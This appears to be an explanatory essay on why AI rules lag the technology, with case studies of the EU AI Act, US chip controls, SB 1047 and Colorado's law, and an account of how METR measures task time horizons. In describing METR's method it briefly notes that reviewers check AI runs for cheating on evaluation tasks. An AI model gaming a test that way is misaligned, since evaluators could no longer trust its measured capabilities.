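# Matching planning horizons to decision cycles in AI governance

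## Planning horizons, decision cycles and why AI strains the fit between them

AI governance covers the laws, technical standards and company policies that guide how people build and use artificial intelligence. Anyone who writes such a rule has to guess about the future, because the rule takes time to write and then stays in force for a while. In many fields the guess is easy. For example, a city that adopts a building code this year can expect builders to use much the same materials five years from now. The guess is harder for AI, because models gain new abilities within months while a major law still takes years to pass. The people who write AI rules therefore face the practical question of how far ahead to plan.

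Three kinds of organization make most of the decisions. Legislatures make binding law, such as the European Union's AI Act. They usually need several years to pass a major statute and several more before they reopen it. Standards bodies, which are associations of technical experts such as the International Organization for Standardization, write the detail that laws leave out, such as how to test a system or what records to keep. They typically take a few years to write a new standard and review it about every five years. AI companies decide which models to train and when to release them, and the largest make a release decision every few months.

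### The basic terms

An organization's planning horizon is how far ahead it looks when making a decision. Officials who draft a bill with the next two years' AI models in mind have a two-year planning horizon, whatever happens to the bill.

A decision cycle is the interval at which a body can make or revise a given kind of decision. One body can have several cycles at once. For example, a parliament may pass a budget every year and take up technology law once or twice a decade.

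Lead time and service period describe the life of a single decision. Lead time runs from the start of work on the decision to the day it takes effect, including drafting, negotiation and any grace period after adoption. The service period runs from that day until someone can realistically, and not just legally, revise or replace the rule. Most parliaments could in principle amend any statute next month, but they hardly ever do. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, call statutes "sticky" for this reason. Companies arrange their business around a new law, a compliance industry grows up with an interest in keeping it, and even a badly designed law tends to stay. A legislature that sits every year has a yearly chance to correct its AI law, but the law may still run for ten years before enough members vote to change it.

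The required horizon is the lead time plus the service period, the whole span over which a decision has to hold up. Suppose officials start work on a law in January 2027, the law applies from January 2030, and nobody can realistically amend it before January 2035. The lead time is three years, the service period is five, and the required horizon is eight. If the drafters planned only two years ahead, they considered AI only up to January 2029, a year before the law applied to anyone.

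A body chooses its planning horizon, but its procedures and politics determine its required horizon, which it may never have worked out. If the planning horizon is shorter than the required one, the body can look further ahead, but that helps only if someone can say something useful about AI that many years out. Otherwise it has to shorten the lead time or the service period.

Writing about AI often uses "horizon" in a sense unrelated to planning. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, publishes "time horizons", which its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by the length of task an AI agent can handle, measured by the time a human expert would need. METR estimates them from over a hundred software tasks. If a model has a 50% time horizon of eight hours, METR expects it to succeed about half the time on tasks that would take an expert eight hours.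 The model itself may finish in twenty minutes, and the figure does not measure how far ahead the model, or anyone else, plans. "Task time horizon" is a safer name. The measure is still relevant to governance as a gauge of how fast AI changes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of November 2026, adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

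### Policy lags

Economists studied slow decisions in changing conditions long before AI became a concern. In *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, the American economist Milton Friedman (1948) argued against letting officials adjust taxes, spending and the money supply by their own judgement to smooth out booms and slumps. He worried that a remedy for a slump might take effect only once the recovery was under way, in which case it would add to the disturbance.

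Friedman divided the total delay into three lags: from the need for action to its recognition, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects. The second lag covers both deciding and implementing, and his example shows why it helps to separate them. He pointed out that even if officials had settled in advance exactly which taxes they would change, they would still have to inform taxpayers, print new forms and give everyone time to adjust. Splitting the second lag into a decision lag and an implementation lag gives four lags, which correspond to lead time and service period as follows.

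| Lag | Starts when | Ends when | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | a problem arises | the body notices it | before the lead time |
| Decision | the body starts work | it adopts a rule | in the lead time |
| Implementation | the body adopts the rule | the rule takes effect | in the lead time |
| Effect | the rule takes effect | its results appear | in the service period |

Strictly, then, only the decision and implementation lags make up the lead time, but the other two still matter for planning. A problem may already be old by the time officials start work on it. *Policy Implications of the Neoclassical Perspective*, a textbook chapter, puts the recognition lag for an economic downturn at several months. Friedman noted that this lag could be negative if officials could forecast accurately and act before the need arose, but he thought forecasters' record was so poor that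 officials would do better to judge the present situation promptly. AI rule-makers face the same choice between acting on a forecast and reacting quickly to what they can already see.

A quick decision does not guarantee a quick result. A central bank can buy or sell bonds almost at once, whereas a government needs much longer to change its tax system and longer still to change its spending. Friedman suspected that the order reverses for the time these actions take to have an effect, with spending working fastest and central-bank action slowest, though he described much of this analysis as conjecture. *What Do We Know About Long and Variable Lags?* (2015), a blog post on monetary policy, quotes his later finding that over 18 business cycles, peaks in money growth came on average about 16 months before peaks in business activity. For troughs the average was about 12 months, and individual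 cases ranged from 4 to 29 months. *The Lag from Monetary Policy Actions to Inflation*, which uses British and American data from 1953 to 2001, confirms that the peak effect on inflation takes more than a year. Advances in information processing do not seem to have shortened that delay much.

Those figures describe economies and should not be applied to AI rules, but the distinction between decision lag and effect lag still holds. A standards body that halves its drafting time shortens its decision lag but not its effect lag, so evidence on whether a standard works will still come some way into the service period. Reversing a policy adds another delay. In a 1961 article excerpted on the website of AIER, an American economic research institute, Friedman observed that inertia and political considerations make it harder for officials to promptly reverse a policy that has turned out wrong.

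### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The pacing problem is the claim that law cannot keep up with technology. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), a paper on judging AI policy proposals in bulk, describes it as a structural inability of legal institutions and cites work by Gary Marchant and Lyria Bennett Moses from 2011 and 2007. "Structural" means that even diligent legislators would have this problem. Some technologies end up under rules that no longer fit them, and others have no rules.

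Larry Downes, a consultant and business journalist with a law degree, put the idea this way in 1998, as quoted by Selby (2010) in a review of one of his later books: "Social, political, and economic systems change incrementally, but technology changes exponentially." By 2009 Downes had replaced political systems with legal ones in his list of slow-changing systems, according to *Even Chinese Communists Understand the Fundamental Law of Disruption* (2011), a blog post by an admirer. He called this the Law of Disruption, but it is closer to a slogan than to a measurement, since legal change has no agreed unit that can be compared with the speed of a computer chip. The complaint is also old. Selby retells a story from Downes's book in which a lawyer told the US Supreme Court, during a dispute over railway charges that began in the late 1800s, that old laws could not apply to the kind of competition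 railways had created.

The Collingridge dilemma is named after David Collingridge, a British scholar who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people could still change its course, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know enough, but changing the technology is by then expensive and takes a long time, as Genus and Stirling (2018) explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Control becomes costly because businesses and users have by then built their lives and incomes around the technology and resist change. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) uses the dilemma to frame the question of when to act on AI.

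The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma seem to be separate problems. The encyclopedia entry *Collingridge dilemma* quotes Adam Thierer, a critic of precautionary regulation, who disagrees and considers the dilemma "simply a restatement of the pacing problem" with more stress on its social causes. But a legislature that could pass a law in an afternoon would have no pacing problem and would still face Collingridge's dilemma, because in the early years it would not know what to forbid and in the later years it would face an entrenched industry. Collingridge also drew his argument largely from nuclear power, pollution and the car, which developed over decades and left legislators plenty of time.

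The pacing problem is largely about lead time, while Collingridge's remedy concerns what happens after a decision. He wanted societies to prefer decisions they could correct cheaply, keep several technical options open, and avoid depending on a few very large and specialised installations. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with this advice. Applied to rules, Collingridge's advice supports short service periods.

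*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article covering some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, concludes that the dilemma is real but that societies have often managed it. They did well where a new technology caused harm by a familiar route, such as a known pollutant. They also did well with nuclear power and aviation, where a fairly small number of competent organisations could build precaution into their routines. They had less success with "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities". General-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, looks much more like that last group, although it shares one advantage with nuclear power, since few organisations train the leading models. The article also notes that regulators allowed millions of dirty cars onto the roads and cleaned them up afterwards, which counts as a success only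 if the damage in the meantime was not irreversible.

### How the mismatch looks for AI

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) was written with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It observes that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, so the technology can change while a law is still being made. For example, some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers, which may weaken such rules.

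*Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a Delphi study on the future of European AI policy, in which researchers questioned a panel of experts over several rounds. Most respondents expected AI development to outpace governments' capacity to regulate it over the next decade, and they considered this very undesirable. A panel's forecast is weaker evidence than a record of laws that failed, and one respondent was more hopeful because instruments exist for changing the law.

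Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma". Evidence about the risks of AI emerges slowly, which economists would call a long recognition lag. Policymakers who act before the evidence arrives may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait may leave society exposed. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, with one difference that matters a good deal for planning. Collingridge feared that the technology would become hard to change, whereas Bengio and colleagues warn that rules made early could.

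Dickinson and Frazier think the hardening of rules is by far the greater danger. They argue that lawmakers err far more often by rushing than by delaying, and cite a Californian flammability rule for furniture that became in effect a national standard and filled homes with flame retardants whose harm to health emerged only later. They would leave most AI harms to the courts, which apply general principles such as negligence to new facts as cases arise, and would use legislation only to fill narrow, temporary gaps. The argument is persuasive for defamation by a chatbot or an accident with an autonomous machine, where a court can order compensation afterwards, but much weaker for harms too large or too permanent for any court to remedy.

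## What it means for an AI rule to be outdated when it takes effect

Dickinson and Frazier worry about laws that stay in force too long. Several AI rules, however, no longer fitted the technology when they took effect, and others never took effect. Only some of these rules were outdated because AI moved quickly, though commentators tend to describe all of them that way.

A rule is outdated when it takes effect if it can no longer do what its authors intended because of something that changed, or failed to happen, between the day they settled its text and the day its duties began to apply. This can happen in four ways.

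- Category shift: the rule governs one kind of AI system, and a different kind has become the one that matters.
- Number drift: the rule uses a figure as a stand-in for something harder to measure, such as how dangerous a model is, and the figure no longer tracks it.
- Missing machinery: the rule relies on technical standards, inspectors or detailed regulations that nobody has finished.
- Political reversal: the people in power no longer want the rule.

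Of these problems, changes in AI cause only category shift and most number drift. If AI had stopped changing on the day the text was final, standards would still have been late and a new government would still have disliked its predecessor's rule. A longer planning horizon therefore helps only against category shift and number drift, since even a perfect ten-year forecast of AI would not have given officials enough inspectors.

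| Rule | What it was meant to control | Main trouble |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Risky uses of AI, such as hiring and lending | Missing machinery, some political reversal |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose chapter | The most capable models | Category shift in the draft, number drift in the final law |
| US chip controls, October 2022 | Exports of advanced AI chips to China | Number drift, through deliberate avoidance |
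| Executive Order 14110 | Reporting on very large US models | Political reversal |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Worldwide exports of chips and model files | Political reversal |
| Colorado AI Act | AI in decisions about jobs, housing and the like | Political reversal, some missing machinery |
| California's SB 1047 | The largest and costliest models | Never became law; number drift likely |

### The EU AI Act's two targets

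The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Its draft sorted AI by what people use it for, banning a few uses, allowing others under strict conditions as "high-risk", and leaving most alone. The final law keeps that structure. The Commission's *AI Act* page lists scoring exams, sorting job applicants' CVs and rating people's credit among the high-risk uses.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nineteen months after the proposal. Unlike those earlier products, ChatGPT has no specific purpose that its maker can name, because users choose whether the model behind it sorts CVs, marks exams or writes poems. This widely discussed product therefore had no obvious place in the bill. The category shift happened while the bill was still going through the EU's legislative process, and Parliament and the Council of member states responded by adding a chapter on general-purpose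 AI models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing. Negotiators reached agreement in December 2023, and the EU published the law on 12 July 2024.

Nick Clegg, who was Meta's president of global affairs during the last stages of those negotiations, thinks that once lawmakers had seen the technology change, they should have paused to ask whether they needed a different law instead of retrofitting the bill (Constantin, 2026, *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*). He called the result "a dog's dinner". Clegg had an interest, since Meta builds models that the new chapter covers, but his criticism is reasonable.

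It is less clear that a pause would have helped. The Act took almost 39 months from proposal to publication. If lawmakers had started over in January 2023 and worked at the same pace, they would have published in spring 2026, and AI had changed again by then. Clegg would presumably answer that a shorter law could have been finished sooner.

*A Moving Target*, Leicht's essay on when to regulate AI, argues that the Act fell behind the technology twice. Lawmakers first focused on deployed systems, and the field moved to general-purpose models. They then added a chapter focused on the computing power and pre-release checks of those models, and the field moved to models that improve by computing more when they answer.

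### What happened to the 10^25 threshold

The new chapter places extra duties on developers of the most capable models, such as assessing large-scale risks and reporting serious incidents. Article 51 provides two ways to identify these models, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025). A model qualifies if evaluations show "high-impact capabilities", and the law presumes it has them if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it. Counting operations is easier than measuring capabilities, so in practice classification depends mostly on the operation count.

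The number was a sensible choice. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with Google DeepMind's policy staff, explains why. When lawmakers drafted the Act, 90 to 99% of the computing used to train a model went into pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text. More pre-training reliably produced a more capable model.

On 12 September 2024, two months after the Act's publication, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had given it extra "reasoning training", and users could raise its performance by letting it compute for longer. Epoch AI compares the strongest setting of o1 with GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on, and reports that the score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose from 48% to 77%. The extra training probably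 took less than a tenth of the computing used for GPT-4o's pre-training, and Epoch AI thinks the same amount of additional pre-training would have made almost no difference. These are outside guesses, since OpenAI publishes little, but even a fairly large error would not change the conclusion that reasoning training improved the model far more than the same amount of pre-training would have.

The philosopher Toby Ord worked out what this does to a legal threshold. Computing that a model uses when it answers, as opposed to when its developer trains it, is called inference. In Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, a rule of thumb converts one into the other, with both quantities counted in powers of ten:

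effective training compute = actual training compute + 0.7 × increase in inference

If a company trains a model with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold, it needs about 1.4 (1 ÷ 0.7) powers of ten more inference to match a model trained at the threshold. That is roughly 27 times as much computing per answer. In Ord's more extreme example, the same model uses 10,000 times the inference, or four powers of ten. This has about the same effect as 2.8 powers of ten more training, so the model performs almost like one trained with 10^27 operations, a hundred times the threshold.

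Ord cautions that extra inference helps most with tasks whose answers someone can check, such as mathematics and programming, and that many techniques reach a plateau beyond which more computing adds nothing. He also explains that lawmakers cannot simply add inference to the count, because the threshold classifies a fixed model, while the amount of inference depends on how each user runs it. In *Beyond Training*, a survey of possible controls on inference, Ansari (2026) finds that the EU's threshold and its American and British counterparts all attach no duty to inference.

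Governments and industry have mostly made the opposite complaint, that the threshold catches too many models. Kumar and Manning counted about 30 public models above 10^25 operations in April 2025 and expected between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028 (*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, 2025). France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to spare their own companies (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, 2025), and experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission was then planning to brief member states on an update. By April 2026 it had not committed to one (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026), and the threshold was still 10^25 that September.

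These complaints conflict. Raising the threshold would free ordinary models from duties never meant for them, but it would also widen the gap that Ord describes. Epoch AI notes that if developers had only become more efficient at pre-training, policymakers could cope by updating the threshold periodically. But the training process itself has changed. A single sum of operations now adds together kinds of computing that contribute very unequally to capability, and changing the threshold does not fix that.

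Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of its Claude models of that year, including some that pushed the frontier, with no more than 10^26 operations. That figure includes the later stages of training as well as pre-training. "In many cases they used considerably less," the article adds. backslashN (2026), who quoted that line on the web forum LessWrong the next day in *backslashN's Shortform*, saw the disclosure as bad news for any international agreement that relies on monitoring large computing clusters. The disclosure covers only one company and only most of its models, so Anthropic's very strongest models may have used more. Still, a threshold of 10^26, which American rule-makers preferred, would have missed frontier models in 2026. The EU's lower threshold probably caught many of them, along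 with a lot of unremarkable models.

### The postponement of 2026

The AI Act's best-known delay concerns its high-risk duties, the part of the law that Parliament and the Council had changed least since 2021. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI inside products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to postpone both dates, for reasons other than number drift.

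| Part of the Act | Original start | Current start | Months from proposal to current start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First eight banned practices | 2 February 2025 | unchanged | 45 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged | 51 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 79 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 87 |

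Published accounts of the Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), disagree about its dates. According to the Official Journal text, Parliament took its position on 16 June 2026, the Council decided on 29 June, and the two presidents signed on 8 July, whereas the European Parliament's briefing gives 29 May as the date the two institutions adopted it. The main delay, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, is sixteen months, the figure the law firm Cooley gives, though some commentators describe it as seventeen.

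Seventy-nine months is more than six and a half years, and the true lead time is longer because the Commission had been consulting on AI legislation since early 2020. As of December 2026, the hiring and lending rules do not yet apply. They are due to apply almost exactly five years after ChatGPT appeared.

The Omnibus passed quickly. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and it came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline it moved. Lawmakers split it from a larger package to meet that deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Its quick passage qualifies Dickinson and Frazier's point that statutes are hard to change. A law may be easiest to change between its adoption and its application, when fewer businesses have a stake in keeping it and those that have yet to comply welcome a delay.

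The Omnibus's preamble attributes the problem to unfinished technical standards and to national governments' delay in setting up authorities and assessment procedures. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli argues that commentators put too much blame on the standards. She considers the governments' delay more serious because companies can lawfully show compliance in other ways, but the Act cannot operate without national enforcers.

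Lobbying also played a part, though it is hard to say how much. Mukherjee and Meijer (2025) reported the proposal for Reuters under a headline saying the EU was delaying its rules "after Big Tech pushback". CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the delay and wanted more, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). It also asked the EU, unsuccessfully, to raise the compute threshold. A campaigner at Finance Watch, also in Euronews, called the plan "deregulate to accelerate". The text of the Omnibus gives some support to the view that lobbying mattered. If late standards had been the only problem, lawmakers would only have needed to change the dates. They also narrowed the definition of a safety component, moved machinery out of the main high-risk regime and softened the duty on companies to train their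 staff in AI, which looks more like a modest political retreat.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues instead, in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), that the Act's difficulties are mostly ones of design. The same standards are supposed to serve health care, policing and education, which have little in common. Few bodies are competent to assess one product under several EU laws at once, and only a handful of leading developers can judge with confidence whether a model crosses 10^25 operations. On this view, much of the Act was never outdated, because it would have worked badly in 2021 too, and postponement prolongs companies' uncertainty. Her argument is strongest on the standards and the assessment bodies. The first of the standards appeared in October 2026 and the rest are still in preparation, so companies may still be waiting when the new deadline arrives,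 as she suspects. Her argument is weaker on the threshold, which worked tolerably well while pre-training dominated.

The delay also gives companies more time to exempt their systems from the high-risk duties, which are not retroactive. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a system before the deadline, the Omnibus lets it keep selling the same type and model without meeting those duties, as long as the design stays the same. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, warned that this could leave some sensitive systems permanently outside the law. The risk is greatest for systems that nobody changes, since companies that often update their products will eventually lose the exemption.

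### American chip controls

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if it met thresholds for both computing performance and the speed of data exchange with other chips. The data threshold was 600 gigabytes per second, which Nvidia's leading data-centre chip, the A100, reached. By early November Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing performance but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. It later modified its next chip, the H100, in the same way to make the H800.

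The Bureau closed the gap in October 2023 by dropping the data-rate limit and judging chips on total performance and on performance for their size. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, to fit under the new limits.

This is number drift, since the figure stopped separating the chips that Washington feared from the others. The cause was Nvidia's response to the rule rather than AI progress. The A800 was a slightly worse version of an existing chip, and Nvidia would have had the same reason to make it if AI had not been advancing. Nvidia could modify a product within weeks, while the Bureau needed a year to revise its rule. Any published limit on a product invites this kind of redesign, and forecasting AI further ahead would have helped less than asking how a chip designer would respond as soon as the rule came out.

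### Executive Order 14110 and the Diffusion Rule

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required companies to report to the government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. It also covered cloud providers and other operators of very large computing clusters, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes as those above 10^20 operations per second with fast internal networks. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, less than fifteen months later.

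The order ended because a different party won an election, and its computing threshold was not yet out of date. The threshold had been set above every model publicly known at the time, which left room for growth, and Kumar and Manning still found only two public models above it in April 2025. The order also directed the Commerce Department to revise it. If the order were still in force, Kaplan's figures suggest that many frontier models would now fall below the threshold. Developers also increasingly train models on text written by other models, and Epoch AI notes that the order, unlike the EU's AI Act, did not count the computing used to produce that text.

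The AI Diffusion Rule came from the same administration in its last week. Published on 15 January 2025, it set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with different treatment for different groups of countries. It also controlled exports of the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies were to comply from 15 May, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it, so the rule's service period was zero. Officials said it would have burdened American companies and offended allied countries. They did not argue that chips or models had changed since January, and neither had changed enough in those four months to matter.

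Both rules came from the executive branch, which can issue and reverse rules quickly. An administration that wants a rule to last past the next election has to consider who might win, and forecasts of AI capabilities don't help with that.

### SB 1047

California nearly enacted a law of this type. SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers to write safety plans, submit to audits and be able to shut a model down. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous.

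Leicht thought in mid-2025 that it would already have been hard to classify the leading models using the bill's thresholds, a judgement that can now be tested against Kaplan's disclosure. The drafters had expected the number to become outdated, so it was to hold only until the start of 2027, after which a state agency could set a new one. On Anthropic's figures, it would have missed frontier models before that date, so even a planned life of about two years would have been slightly too long.

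SB 1047 never took effect, so it is weaker evidence than an enacted law would be. Anthropic might have run its training differently under the bill, which also covered modified versions of the models it regulated. Still, Newsom's objection has held up better than most 2024 predictions about AI policy. That does not show the veto was right, because a law that covered only some of the leading models would still have required safety plans for those.

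### Colorado

Colorado passed the first broad American state law on AI in May 2024. It covered systems that help decide who gets jobs, housing, health care and similar necessities, and it required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to assess their systems' effects every year. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before its effective date of 1 February 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026).

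Colorado legislators tried twice in 2025 to amend the state's AI Act but could not agree on the substance. Governor Polis was worried about the cost to businesses and to state and local government, according to Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025), and a special session in August only postponed the start to 30 June 2026. In April 2026 a federal court suspended enforcement in a case where Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department were both challenging the law as unconstitutional, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists* (2026). On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

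Colorado replaced its original AI Act before it applied to anyone. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the yearly assessments but keeps duties to disclose and keep records, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. EPIC, an American privacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that this removes important safety and testing requirements.

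Nothing in this history turns on AI progress. The replacement still covers automated systems in consequential decisions about people's lives, which is what the 2024 law covered, so legislators evidently did not think the category had shifted. There was no compute threshold to drift. What changed was how much regulation politicians would accept once businesses and the federal government had pushed back. (A court order does not fit neatly under any of the four kinds. Since the federal government had joined the challenge, political reversal comes closest.)

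The lack of final implementing rules has now become a separate, smaller problem. The state's attorney general issued revised draft rules on 6 October 2026, less than three months before the start date. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) complained that final rules would arrive only shortly before companies had to obey them and asked for a grace period of at least twelve months. The start date had not changed by 20 November, when Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, advised companies to prepare for it.

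### Rules that have aged better

The use-based parts of the AI Act have in one respect lasted well, although they looked badly aimed when ChatGPT appeared. Such rules describe what someone does to someone else, which changes more slowly than the technology. A program that sorts job applicants raises the same worries whether it runs on a simple statistical formula or on a model from 2026. The Omnibus changed the dates for such systems but left the core list of uses in place. The bans on the first eight practices, which include social scoring and emotion recognition at work, have applied since February 2025.

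However, a list of uses can become outdated when new uses emerge that it doesn't cover. The Omnibus added a ninth ban, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, and its preamble cites technological and social developments since the Act's adoption as the reason. Raposo, who is scathing about most of the Omnibus, calls this a good rule that closes a real gap, which opened within about two years of the Act's publication.

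The parts of the Act that started on time needed the least from other bodies. The bans required no technical standards, and the duties on general-purpose models could begin with a code of practice. The duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot is simple enough to follow without an assessor. If companies can follow a rule from its text alone, missing standards or assessors largely don't affect it, whatever the pace of AI development.

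Leicht makes a similar case for transparency, by which he means reporting requirements, whistleblower protection and outside testing. These measures do not depend on how a company builds its models, and they help officials notice when the technology changes direction. He does not think they are enough, because the problems he expects from advanced AI go well beyond a lack of information. He doubts that a rule that leaves out the technical details can deal with those problems.

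Compute thresholds have aged better as a first filter than as the sole test of who carries the heavy duties. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended them as a filter for choosing models to study more closely, with regular updates and other measures alongside, and Epoch AI still sees merit in that. A company knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, auditors can check the figure afterwards, and it is comparable across companies. Wrongly including a few models does little harm if inclusion leads only to a closer look, but it matters more when the number alone decides who carries the heavy duties. The AI Act falls in between, since it treats the number as a presumption.

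Very general laws hardly become outdated, but they leave companies uncertain about how to comply. The EU's data protection regulation, GDPR, has applied since 2018 and has no provisions on chatbots, but authorities use it to regulate them. Clegg considers this a defect, and points out that 27 national authorities, and 17 in Germany alone, now regulate generative AI with a law that predates it.

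## How far ahead AI capabilities can be forecast

Looking further ahead protects a rule against category shift and number drift only if somebody can forecast AI that far. Some things can be forecast much further ahead than others. Tide tables are accurate years ahead, while a weather forecast for a particular day is of little use beyond a week or two.

The forecast range of a quantity is how far ahead it can be forecast accurately enough for the decision at hand, so it depends on the decision as well as the quantity. Suppose one official has to decide whether a country needs an AI testing institute, and another has to choose the tests it will run in 2029. The first only needs to know that models will keep improving. The second needs a fair idea of what models will be able to do then, so a forecast that is good enough for the first may be useless to the second.

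Much of the evidence on AI concerns METR's task time horizon. METR has measured models going back to 2019 on this same scale, so people can check forecasts against results.

### How METR measures the task time horizon

1. METR collects tasks, 228 of them in the version it introduced in January 2026. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result.
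2. It times people on the tasks. Skilled contractors typically make about four attempts at each, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow attempt distorts less. For 29% of the tasks it has no usable timings and relies on an expert's estimate.
3. It runs each AI model six times on every task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. For each model, it fits a curve that relates the length of a task to the chance of success.
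5. It finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. This is the model's task time horizon.
6. It plots the horizons of successive leading models against their release dates and fits an exponential trend, which gives the doubling time.

The curve in the fourth step has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success and t is the time a person needs. The number α reflects the model's ability, and β reflects how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50% the left side is zero, so the task time horizon is 2^(α/β).

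A model with a two-hour horizon may reliably complete some two-hour tasks and reliably fail others, rather than having an even chance on each. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are also new to each task, so someone who already knew the project might finish a two-hour task much faster.

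Regulators may care more about what a model does reliably than about what it does half the time. METR also reports horizons at 80% reliability, but it explains in a January note (METR, 2026) that it could not estimate horizons at 99% reliability without a much larger and better set of tasks.

### The doubling time since 2025

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
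| January 2026, models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

The first estimate comes from METR's original paper, by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who also said that the trend might have sped up in 2024. The best models at the time had horizons of around 50 minutes.

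In January 2026 METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and measured 14 models again. The long-run doubling time stayed the same, but recent progress looked faster, partly because the tasks had changed. The doubling time for models since 2024 was 109 days on the old set and 89 on the enlarged one. Estimates for individual models changed much more, with one version of GPT-4 falling by 57% and GPT-5 rising by 55%.

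METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, already described even the new tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do most of them. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The update that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. It adds much longer tasks and open-ended tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on the open-ended ones. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

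A plausible reason for the gap is that developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever scored well. This works well when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and less well when success is hard to define or takes months to show. The 3.6-month figure should therefore not be applied to tasks like choosing a research direction.

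### Checks on the measure

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-examines METR's human timings, which METR treats as exactly known although a task's time may rest on a few attempts or on someone's estimate. Allowing for this uncertainty changed doubling times by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less secure. A systematic timing error as large as the usual difference between people would make them too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, and taking failed human attempts into account raises them by 28 to 47%.

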